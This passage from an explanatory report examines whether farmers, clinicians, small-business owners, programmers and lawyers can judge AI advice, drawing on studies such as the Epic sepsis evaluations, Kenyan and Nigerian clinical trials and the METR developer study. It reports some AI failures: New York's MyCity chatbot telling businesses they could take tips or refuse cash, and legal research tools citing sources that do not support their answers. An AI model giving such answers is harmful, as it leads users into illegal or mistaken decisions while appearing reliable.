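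The farmers may have had good reasons. The percentages show how often the advice helped, but not how badly it failed the rest of the time, and a farmer might sensibly prefer more frequent small failures to a rare ruinous one. Most of the farmers reported good or excellent experience with their own adviser over the past five years, and mostly bad experience with earlier, non-AI decision tools. Massfeller and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as fear that an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about a particular farm or ignore long-term risks. Some of these worries are about the AI's accuracy, which the survey had already specified, but farmers could reasonably doubt that figure.

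Farmers who distrust decision tools can miss out on their benefits. Massfeller and colleagues cite research in which such tools halved fungicide use compared with spraying by the calendar, without increasing disease.

The University of Vermont describes an experiment, led by Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech, in which more than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America evaluated AI tools that differed in cost, accuracy, precision, data requirements and data ownership. Cost and control over data mattered most to the advisers. They preferred tools that were easy to use over highly accurate ones that needed a lot of data from the farm. They also wanted to adjust a tool to local conditions, edit its recommendations and check them in the field, and they did not want it to replace their judgement.

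A tool reaches its advertised accuracy only if it gets all the data it needs, so an adviser who can't collect that much data from every client may reasonably choose a less accurate tool. Wanting to edit the advice is also reasonable, since Fronk found advice unsuited to local conditions and the weed scientists found missing label restrictions, and a competent adviser could fix both. Checking in the field also produces the feedback that most app users lack.

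However, advisers have jobs to protect, and the experiment measured their preferences, not whether their edits improve the advice. The experienced tutors described earlier made more errors than the public when the AI was right. A study that graded recommendations before and after advisers edited them would show whether the same happens on farms.

### Which questions a farmer can learn from

Rural 21 lists the most common subjects of FarmerChat queries, including pests and diseases, fertiliser, growing practices, weather and market prices. How much a farmer can learn from the result differs greatly among them. The entries in this table are rough judgements:

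| Question | When the farmer finds out | How clear the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | Next day | Very clear |
| Is this herbicide safe for my crop? | Days | Clear if the crop dies, but slight damage is easy to miss |
| What is eating my maize, and what will kill it? | Days or weeks | Fairly clear, though pests can also disappear by themselves |
| Should I sell now or wait? | Weeks | Clear, if the farmer follows later prices |
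| Should I spray fungicide as a precaution? | Harvest | Unclear, because the disease might never have come |
| How much fertiliser should I use? | Harvest | Unclear, because weather and soil also affect yield |
| When should I sow or harvest? | Harvest | Unclear, without a second field to compare |
| How long must I wait between spraying and harvest? | Perhaps never | Hidden, unless a buyer tests for residues |

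Digital Green's trained model did worst on harvest timing, a subject on which farmers also get little usable feedback. With herbicide labels, farmers can see the results of some mistakes but not others. They soon notice a dead crop, but breaking the rule on waiting times leaves no visible trace.

Selling is unusual because the farmer can also see how the other choice would have turned out. Someone who sold maize in October on an app's advice can look up the December price. If farmers do value digital advice more for selling than for growing, this may be part of the reason.

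## How do clinicians' impressions of AI tools compare with measured results?

Unlike most farms, hospitals often keep records that show whether a piece of advice was right, because a patient's record can contain both a tool's prediction and what the patient turned out to have. Researchers have used such records, and sometimes extra laboratory tests, to check tools that clinicians were already using or were about to use.

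### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

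Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 76% to 83% for its sepsis prediction model. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital and got 63%, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

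Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

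At the alert threshold the team studied, the hospital stays divided up like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The tool flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were right, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

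Most of the correct alerts also added little, because 660 of the 843 patients received antibiotics in time. The other 183 did not, so about one in 38 of all alerts was for a patient whose treatment was late.

### What a ward doctor sees

Suppose a doctor looks after 200 of these patients. The model raises an alert for about 36 of them, 4 with sepsis and 32 without. It raises no alert for the other 164, 9 of whom have sepsis.

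The doctor notices nearly every false alarm, because each one means examining a patient and finding nothing. When the model misses a case, the doctor will probably discover the sepsis from a fever or falling blood pressure, but has little reason to go back and ask why there was no alert. If the doctor connects only one of the nine missed cases with the model, it will seem to have caught 4 out of 5 cases, when it actually caught 4 out of 13.

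The model also seems more reliable than it is when it doesn't raise an alert. About 95% of the Michigan patients without an alert did not have sepsis, but a model that never raised an alert would be right almost as often, because 93% of all patients did not have sepsis.

This doctor would probably conclude that the model raises too many alarms but misses few cases. The doctor would be right about the alarms but badly wrong about the missed cases. If the hospital responds by raising the alert threshold, the model will raise fewer false alarms and miss more cases, and staff may feel that it has improved.

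Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a tool flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alerts are correct. On a ward where only 20 of 1,000 have sepsis, it raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% are correct. Doctors on the two wards could disagree strongly about the tool, even though it distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it equally well on both.

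Epic's sepsis model performed differently from place to place. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* covers a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve ranged from 47% to 83% across published tests.

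University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a later study of 77,000 adults, suggests how the model could impress a doctor without helping. The area under the curve was 87% when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs of the clinicians' own suspicions, such as tests and treatments. A doctor who orders a blood culture and then sees a high score could easily take the score as independent confirmation.

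### A better model that still raises mostly false alarms

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had trained it locally. The area under the curve was between 82% and 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the original model at the same sites. It was still 80% to 90% counting only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

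With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the new model's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. That share is about twice as high, but at least 74% of the alerts were still wrong, so a doctor might not notice the improvement. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from 14 to 37 between sites, which is one reason Wong and colleagues want each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

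Whether an alert was false can depend on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, without showing clinicians the scores. They then applied three definitions, one used mostly in research, one in quality reporting and one in public health surveillance. The share of encounters that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the area under the curve from 85% to 94%. A ward doctor judging alerts from memory is probably not applying any of the three definitions consistently.

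Neither study tested whether the new model saves lives. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult gives written advice to clinicians at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain. Most users are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often see patients without a doctor nearby. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the patient's record in the background as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

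*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to a tool called AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians then graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. With AI Consult, diagnostic errors were 16% less common and treatment errors 13% less common. For treatment errors, that works out to a drop from about 57% of visits to about 49%, or one fewer for every 14 visits.

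Clinicians were even more positive. All 36 who answered a survey about the tool said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. But 21 of the 57 clinicians with access did not respond, and they may have been less enthusiastic. Clinicians also gave a thumbs up to 94.5% of the AI responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight.

In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts left one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who couldn't see them. Penda then sent each clinician a score, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and publicised cases in which an alert had helped, and the rate fell to 20%. The campaign may well have improved care, but it also showed staff a selection of the tool's successes shortly before the survey.

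Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to whether their treatment was right. Patients who the physicians thought had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to go elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A clinician who took patients not going elsewhere as a sign of success could learn to overprescribe.

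OpenAI funded the study, and its staff were among the researchers. An independent panel graded the visits, but two physicians grading the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

### The randomised trial

The later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was designed to measure whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and recruited 9,691 patients in advance. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did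 not establish a benefit.

As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Independent experts were considerably more likely to rate the diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when clinicians had used the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts and ignored 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice of whether to follow the alert was justified only 28% of the time, presumably because clinicians did not fully follow so many sound alerts.

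Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, considers the tool's suggestions helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. In one case, Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold, until the tool displayed a yellow box suggesting a heart check because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard an abnormal whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

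Njeri's opinion that the advice is seldom wrong fits the experts' ratings quite well. But clinicians can't tell from personal experience how much the tool helps patients overall. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment so rarely fails in primary care. Clinicians on Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. Working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, one of them would need more than 12 years to see 139,000 patients, and would have to treat half of them without the tool.

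The trial probably understates what a current tool could do, because GPT-4o is now far behind the best models and Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback. But a better model wouldn't make it much easier for a clinician to notice a small effect on a rare outcome.

### Clinicians' reports and laboratory tests

The clearest comparison of perceived and measured benefit comes from two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, which they could revise after a language model commented on them. The clinic's physician separately examined and treated each patient, then graded both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection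 to patients with relevant symptoms, even when nobody had ordered one.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Health worker said the model helped provide better care | 95% of visits |
| Health worker reported an error by the model | 0.5% of visits |
| Health worker changed a prescription after the comments | 54% of visits |
| Physician found an error in the original plan | 64% of plans |
| Physician found an error in the revised plan | About 63% of plans |

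The last two figures are too close to count as a real difference. Some details improved, and the share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but health workers ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless. The model may have prevented a few serious mistakes, but the evidence is weak.

The 0.5% is probably too low as a measure of what health workers noticed, because anyone who reported an error had to write an explanation. When they left the study, 56% agreed that the model sometimes made errors. Even so, 90% said they trusted its advice.

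The health workers also did not filter the advice well. The model made almost four recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's choice as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that agreed with the physician.

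Three doctors from a university and a teaching hospital also reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined those same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. This matters for Penda's results because the experts there also graded notes rather than patients, and a language model can make a note more complete without making the care much better. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI models grade the visits, the fall in treatment errors was larger than when physicians graded them, perhaps because AI Consult had taught clinicians to write notes that language models grade well.

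The doctors who only read the notes may have been right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom these doctors saw more value in the extra care the model recommended. They had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the on-site physicians may have known which patients would keep up the treatment. Finding out who was right would require following the patients for years.

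### Doctors who discount a good signal

Health workers in Kano thought the model helped more than the tests could confirm. By contrast, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, found many physicians in Denmark too sceptical of AI. They gave 372 primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection and asked them to estimate the chance of infection before and after seeing a test result. Half were told that the result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test strip, and half that it came from an AI tool that analysed the patient's records. Both tests were described as detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one, so physicians should have given the result the same weight either way.

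Physicians changed their estimates 41% less when a result came from the AI than when it came from a dipstick. About 34% mostly ignored the AI, compared with 7% for the dipstick. Those who mostly ignored the AI were more likely to mention distrust of AI or a lack of transparency. They tended to work in clinics that used less technology, and they did not prescribe antibiotics noticeably better or worse than their colleagues.

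The physicians also gave the AI's negative results too little weight. At the stated accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection (0.8/0.4) and a negative one cuts them to a third (0.2/0.6). A physician who starts at a 50% probability of infection should therefore move to 67% after a positive result or 25% after a negative one. The estimates by Huang and colleagues imply that this physician would drop to about 23% after a negative dipstick, but only to about 35% after a negative AI result. Physicians were also 15 percentage points less likely to cancel a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

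Physicians who used the AI took its positive results as seriously as the dipstick's but underrated its negative ones. General distrust of the AI's stated accuracy would not explain this, because it would weaken both kinds of result. A doctor might reasonably distrust an accuracy figure supplied with a new tool, since Epic's figure did not hold up at Michigan. Huang and colleagues think the difference comes from training, because medical schools teach that a negative dipstick of this kind is good for ruling out infection. Before seeing the stated figures, the physicians had also guessed the dipstick's accuracy fairly well, at 76% sensitivity and 50% specificity.

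In another part of the experiment, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing new. These physicians changed their estimates just as much as those who learned that the two results were independent. When the redundant dipstick was positive, they prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often as with the AI result alone. Doctors who see the sepsis score rise after they order a blood culture could likewise mistake the rise for new evidence when it only reflects their own suspicion.

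The AI tool and the patients were hypothetical, so the experiment shows how physicians react to a new tool but not how their trust would change after a year of using it. Other research is also mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than inexperienced ones, though the results were inconsistent. It also found that clinicians' existing attitudes affected whether they accepted the advice, and that explanations could raise trust in wrong advice, as Blanchard and colleagues found. Experience may partly explain why Kenyan clinical officers and Nigerian health workers were so much more positive than Danish physicians, but the tools and the available alternatives were also very different.

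### Which mistakes a clinician finds out about

Clinicians can learn most from advice they can check the same day. Njeri could test the yellow alert with a stethoscope within a minute, and the specialist later confirmed what Njeri had heard. If a tool suggests a malaria test, the result often comes back before the patient goes home. After a few dozen such suggestions, a clinician would have a fair idea of how often the tests come back positive.

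A urine culture takes two to four days, which is quick enough for a doctor to check an AI's prediction against it, provided the doctor sends a sample and looks at the result. A doctor who sends samples only when in doubt will run into verification bias again. Blood pressure treatment gives much weaker feedback, because the stroke it is meant to prevent may be years away and might never have happened even without treatment.

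Missing advice is hard to learn from because people may not notice that it is missing. In Kano, about 49 of the 449 patients in the anaemia analysis had symptoms and an abnormal blood test. The health workers' original plans left out the test for about 45 of them, and the revised plans for about 44. The on-site physicians, whose judgement was the standard for much of the study, also left it out for about 45. Without the researchers' extra tests, the health workers, the physicians and the language model would all have seemed to agree that most of these patients did not need a blood test.

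The same would have happened in Nairobi if the tool had shown green for the boy with the heart defect. Njeri would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home. If another hospital had found the defect months later, nobody there would have known about the green light, and Njeri might never have heard about the diagnosis.

Running a tool silently can recover some of this information. Penda did so for clinicians without access to AI Consult, and the logs contained several red alerts for a young adult with chest pain who later died. But alert logs can't show problems the tool didn't flag. Finding a needed referral that both the tool and the clinician missed requires testing or following up patients who seemed fine.

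## Can owners of small firms tell good AI advice from bad?

An owner who asks a chatbot whether to cut prices or stock a new product usually has no independent way to test the advice, only the firm's own accounts. Owners watch sales and profits closely, but these change for many reasons besides the advice, so they are a poor guide to whether any single recommendation was good.

### What an owner can learn from the accounts

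Suppose a shop sells $10,000 of goods in an average month, and a typical month is $2,000 above or below that. The owner follows a chatbot's advice about the window display, and it raises sales by 3%, or $300. If the owner compares the month before with the month after, there is a 46% chance that sales will have fallen. Even if the owner compares a full year before with a full year after, the chance is 36%. Bad advice can also look good, because if it lowers sales by 3%, there is a 46% chance that sales will be higher in the month after than in the month before.

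Looking at profit instead of sales doesn't help, because both the gain and the noise are larger relative to profit. If stock costs the shop 60% of its sales and rent is $3,000, its average profit is $1,000. The extra $300 of sales adds $120 to profit, a gain of 12%, but an ordinary bad month cuts profit by $800, or 80%.

Some advice also moves sales and profit in opposite directions. Suppose the chatbot recommends a 10% price cut, and the shop then sells 20% more goods. Sales rise from $10,000 to $10,800, but the cost of stock rises from $6,000 to $7,200, so profit falls from $1,000 to $600. The owner sees a busier shop and more money coming in, and could easily conclude that the advice was good even though profit fell by 40%.

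Larger effects are easier to detect, especially if the owner alternates days with and without the change. If daily sales vary by 30%, an owner could detect a 20% increase from a display after about 35 days with it and 35 without, by the formula used earlier to compare two tools. Owners can test a display or a lunch offer this way, but not a decision they can't switch on and off, such as signing a lease.

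Large companies can test much smaller changes because they can treat some customers differently from others at the same time. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment on 4.77 million consumers, in which an online retailer added AI-generated product descriptions to the human-written ones for some shoppers and not others. A corner shop that followed the same advice might never find out whether it worked.

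### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Researchers can avoid some of this noise by comparing many small firms. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The owners ran food stalls, poultry farms, clothes shops and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

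The researchers randomly gave half of the owners a business adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It offered three to five suggestions for each question, and the owner could type a number to get more detail on one. The other half got links to standard business training guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. All the owners reported their sales and profits in three surveys before the trial and four in the two months after it began.

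The researchers combined sales and profits into one index, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread between firms). They had announced in advance that they would compare firms in the top and bottom halves of this index before the trial. These are the results, with approximate changes in sales and profits:

| Firms | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% interval | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
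| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | 3% to 4% better |
| Bottom half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% worse |
| Top half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | 15% better |

The average effect could easily be zero, but the gap of 0.27 standard deviations between the stronger and weaker halves is much less likely to be due to chance. The journal version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker firms.

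Many owners whose profits suffered from bad AI advice probably couldn't tell it was bad. Otis and colleagues report that average monthly profit in the group without AI rose by 28% between the earlier surveys and the later ones. If a weaker firm would also have grown by 28%, but bad advice made its profit 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, the owner would still see growth of 18% and no reason to complain about the adviser.

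### Same questions, same advice, different choices

The researchers had all the messages, so they could look for where the two groups began to differ. Owners in both halves sent similar numbers of messages. A model trained on the text of their questions correctly predicted which half an owner belonged to only 49% of the time, no better than chance. The same test on the answers was correct 48% of the time.

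The owners differed in which suggestions they acted on. Each got about 24 on average, far more than anyone could try in two months. Weaker owners tended to pick general ones, such as discounts and advertising. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own firm. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, mentions an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that introduced a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

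If this is right, the average quality of an adviser's suggestions matters less than whether the user can tell the good ones from the bad. Two owners could then receive almost the same advice and correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the adviser had helped them. Community health workers in Kano also had difficulty telling their model's good recommendations from its bad ones.

The evidence on discounts and advertising is weaker than it first looks, though. This table gives the approximate share of owners who mentioned either one when they described recent changes to their business:

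| Firms | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 41% | 53% |
| Top half | 55% | 50% |

The AI adviser made weaker owners about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts and advertising. But stronger owners without AI mentioned them just as often, and their firms were doing well, so these tactics are not bad in themselves. They may have been wrong for the weaker firms, or something else may have caused the weaker firms' losses.

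### How secure is the result?

The loss among weaker firms and the gap between the weaker and stronger halves are fairly solid. After Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run, each result would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the adviser made no difference. The figure for the gain among stronger firms is 9%, so that gain could be a fluke. The researchers had also planned to split the owners by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, and neither made a measurable difference.

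The explanation is much less secure, because it has already changed once. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to harder questions. They wrote that weaker owners tended to ask about serious problems, such as a beauty shop's fall from best seller in the area to nearly last, while stronger owners asked about expansion. In later versions, they found no meaningful difference in the questions. The sales and profit figures were the same in the draft and the later versions, so the researchers were choosing between explanations after seeing the result. They call this part of the work exploratory.

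A third possibility is that firms in the top half had more cash to carry out a good idea properly, whatever their owners' judgement. The researchers assigned the adviser at random, but the firms already differed in strength. A trial could separate the effects of money and judgement by giving some owners of weaker firms a small grant along with the adviser, and others a human coach to help them choose which advice to follow.

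Two months is also a short time. Advertising costs money immediately but may bring in customers later, so some of the weaker firms could have caught up after the surveys ended. The owners reported their own figures, which is another source of error, although both groups answered the same questions.

Before the owners started, the researchers warned them that the AI might give incorrect or unhelpful advice and encouraged them to think carefully about what to act on. Wu had overlooked the small print in his app, but these owners got the warning directly, and the weaker ones still did worse.

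### Trials of newer advisers

GPT-4, the best model available in 2023, is now several generations old. An owner using a current model would probably get more questions about the business before any advice, and could upload a photograph of the accounts for it to read. That should reduce generic advice, but it wouldn't necessarily help the owner choose among two dozen plausible suggestions.

Two trials of newer tools are under way, one in Uganda and one in Tanzania, and neither seems to have reported results yet. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered a study of 332 entrepreneurs in Kampala, half of whom had access to a specially adapted language model from November 2025 to November 2026. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* is the registration for an Innovations for Poverty Action trial in Tanzania,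 where owners of small enterprises can phone a Kiswahili voice assistant with questions. They get five free calls a month for six months, and the trial compares the assistant with recorded training, with both together and with neither.

The Ugandan trial may not settle much about average profits. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that 640 firms were too few to detect the 3% to 4% average gain their best estimate implied. Based on their margin of error, the smallest average gain the trial could have reliably detected was roughly 10% to 14%. With about half as many firms and otherwise similar data, that minimum would be 1.4 times as large.

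In a different kind of experiment, reported in *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers showed some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. The most successful firms gained the most, as in Kenya. But the startups received examples from other companies rather than a chatbot's advice, and their founders have little in common with a milk seller in Nairobi.

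### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

Many owners use AI mainly to save time on tasks such as writing to a supplier or drafting a job advertisement. An experiment with programmers suggests that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them, even though time seems easier to judge than profit.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the AI testing organisation METR studied 16 programmers working on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

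The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics had forecast a 39% time saving, and experts in machine learning 38%.

The programmers had recorded how long each task took. But each did only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, some with AI and some without, so a single programmer could hardly have worked out from their own records whether AI saved time. Taking part in the experiment changed the programmers' opinion by only four percentage points.

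Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and the result has probably reversed. The data cover 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten who had taken part in the first study finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The people and tasks that benefited most were therefore missing from the data. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

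A programmer who felt faster with AI was probably wrong in early 2025 but may well be correct today. The feeling was much the same both times, so it was not evidence of whether AI had sped up the work.

The slowdown doesn't carry over to small firms, because the programmers were experts working on code they knew intimately, where AI had the least to add. A café owner drafting a first employment contract has no such expertise. The misjudgement is more likely to carry over, because most owners don't time their tasks or have anyone review the finished work, so they have worse information than the programmers did. But the study was about speed, and a person who misjudges the time saved may still recognise a wrong answer.

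### When the right answer is written down

Anyone can look up the answers to some of an owner's questions, most clearly those about rules and regulations. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, its project to bring city services together online. In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY asked the chatbot questions and compared its answers with the law.

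The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes serious errors in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. It also told shops they could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020, and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It failed to give the correct minimum wage.

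An owner who followed any of this advice would probably have been pleased with it. A café that stops taking cash saves time at the till and hears nothing from the city until somebody complains. The reporters chose their own questions, though, so their work doesn't show how often ordinary users got wrong answers.

The city kept the chatbot online. According to Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but said the city would fix them. Officials added a notice telling users not to treat the answers as legal advice, corrected some of them and seem to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down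 and posted on its page that the beta test had ended.

Expensive professional products have had problems similar to those of MyCity, which was a free public service. Many lawyers own small firms, and the two largest suppliers of legal databases, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, sell them AI research tools. In 2024 Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested these tools on about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

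LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free" linked citations. Its tool hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions and answered 65% fully and correctly. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool hallucinated on about 33% and answered 42% fully and correctly. GPT-4, working without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

The vendors' claims and the test results contradict each other less than they seem to. LexisNexis said its promise covered only the links, which lead to real documents. But a real case can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, and lawyers care about that at least as much as whether the case exists. Thomson Reuters said its own tests, based on the questions customers actually ask, showed about 90% accuracy. Some of the Stanford questions used false premises to trip the tools up, so the error rate in daily work may well be lower.

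Those tools have changed since 2024, and the best-known later test covered different ones. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published results for ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 legal research questions. All four scored between 74% and 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. By that measure, a lawyer who refuses to use such a tool because it makes mistakes may do worse without it.

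Lawyers can also find a tool's errors much faster than shopkeepers can. If a tool hallucinates on 17% of questions, a lawyer who reads the cited cases has an 84% chance of catching at least one error in the first ten answers. A lawyer who only checks that the links work might use the tool for years without catching any.

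## When is local experience a better guide than the vendor's figures?

A lawyer who reads every case a tool cites, or a doctor who follows up a tool's suggestion with a lab test, gradually builds a set of checked answers to the questions that come up in that office. Most vendors don't have such a set, and thirty of these answers can be a better guide than a vendor's test on 5,000 questions.

Local experience can be a better guide than the vendor's figures because the vendor measured them on its own cases. Those cases may involve other crops, patients or languages, and people who phrase their questions differently. The vendor may also have tested an older version of the tool, and it chose the test questions and the definition of an error for a product it wants to sell.

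In medicine, AI models can do much worse elsewhere than in their developers' tests. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review of AI models tested on outside data. Most did worse on that data, and in almost a quarter of the studies the score fell by more than 10 points out of 100. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) suggest that this happens because many models use data about how a hospital works as well as about the patient's body, and hospitals work differently. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. One of their examples is the Epic sepsis model, which did much worse at Michigan than its vendor's tests had suggested.

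The practitioner also knows what a mistake would cost. Wu's sesame was worth about 150,000 yuan. Suppose an agronomist charges 200 yuan to check a spraying plan and always catches a ruinous one. Checking is then worth the fee if the chance of a ruinous plan is above 200/150,000, or about one in 750, so Wu's decision is the same whether the app gets 2% or 7% of spraying plans wrong. If a mistake would cost only 500 yuan, checking is worth the fee only when the app is wrong more than 40% of the time. The vendor can't calculate this for him because it doesn't know what is in his field.

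Local knowledge can also become an excuse to ignore any statistic, because almost everyone can find something unusual about their own farm or patients. It is more useful to ask how much that difference changes the tool's error rate.

### Two models that tied on the benchmarks

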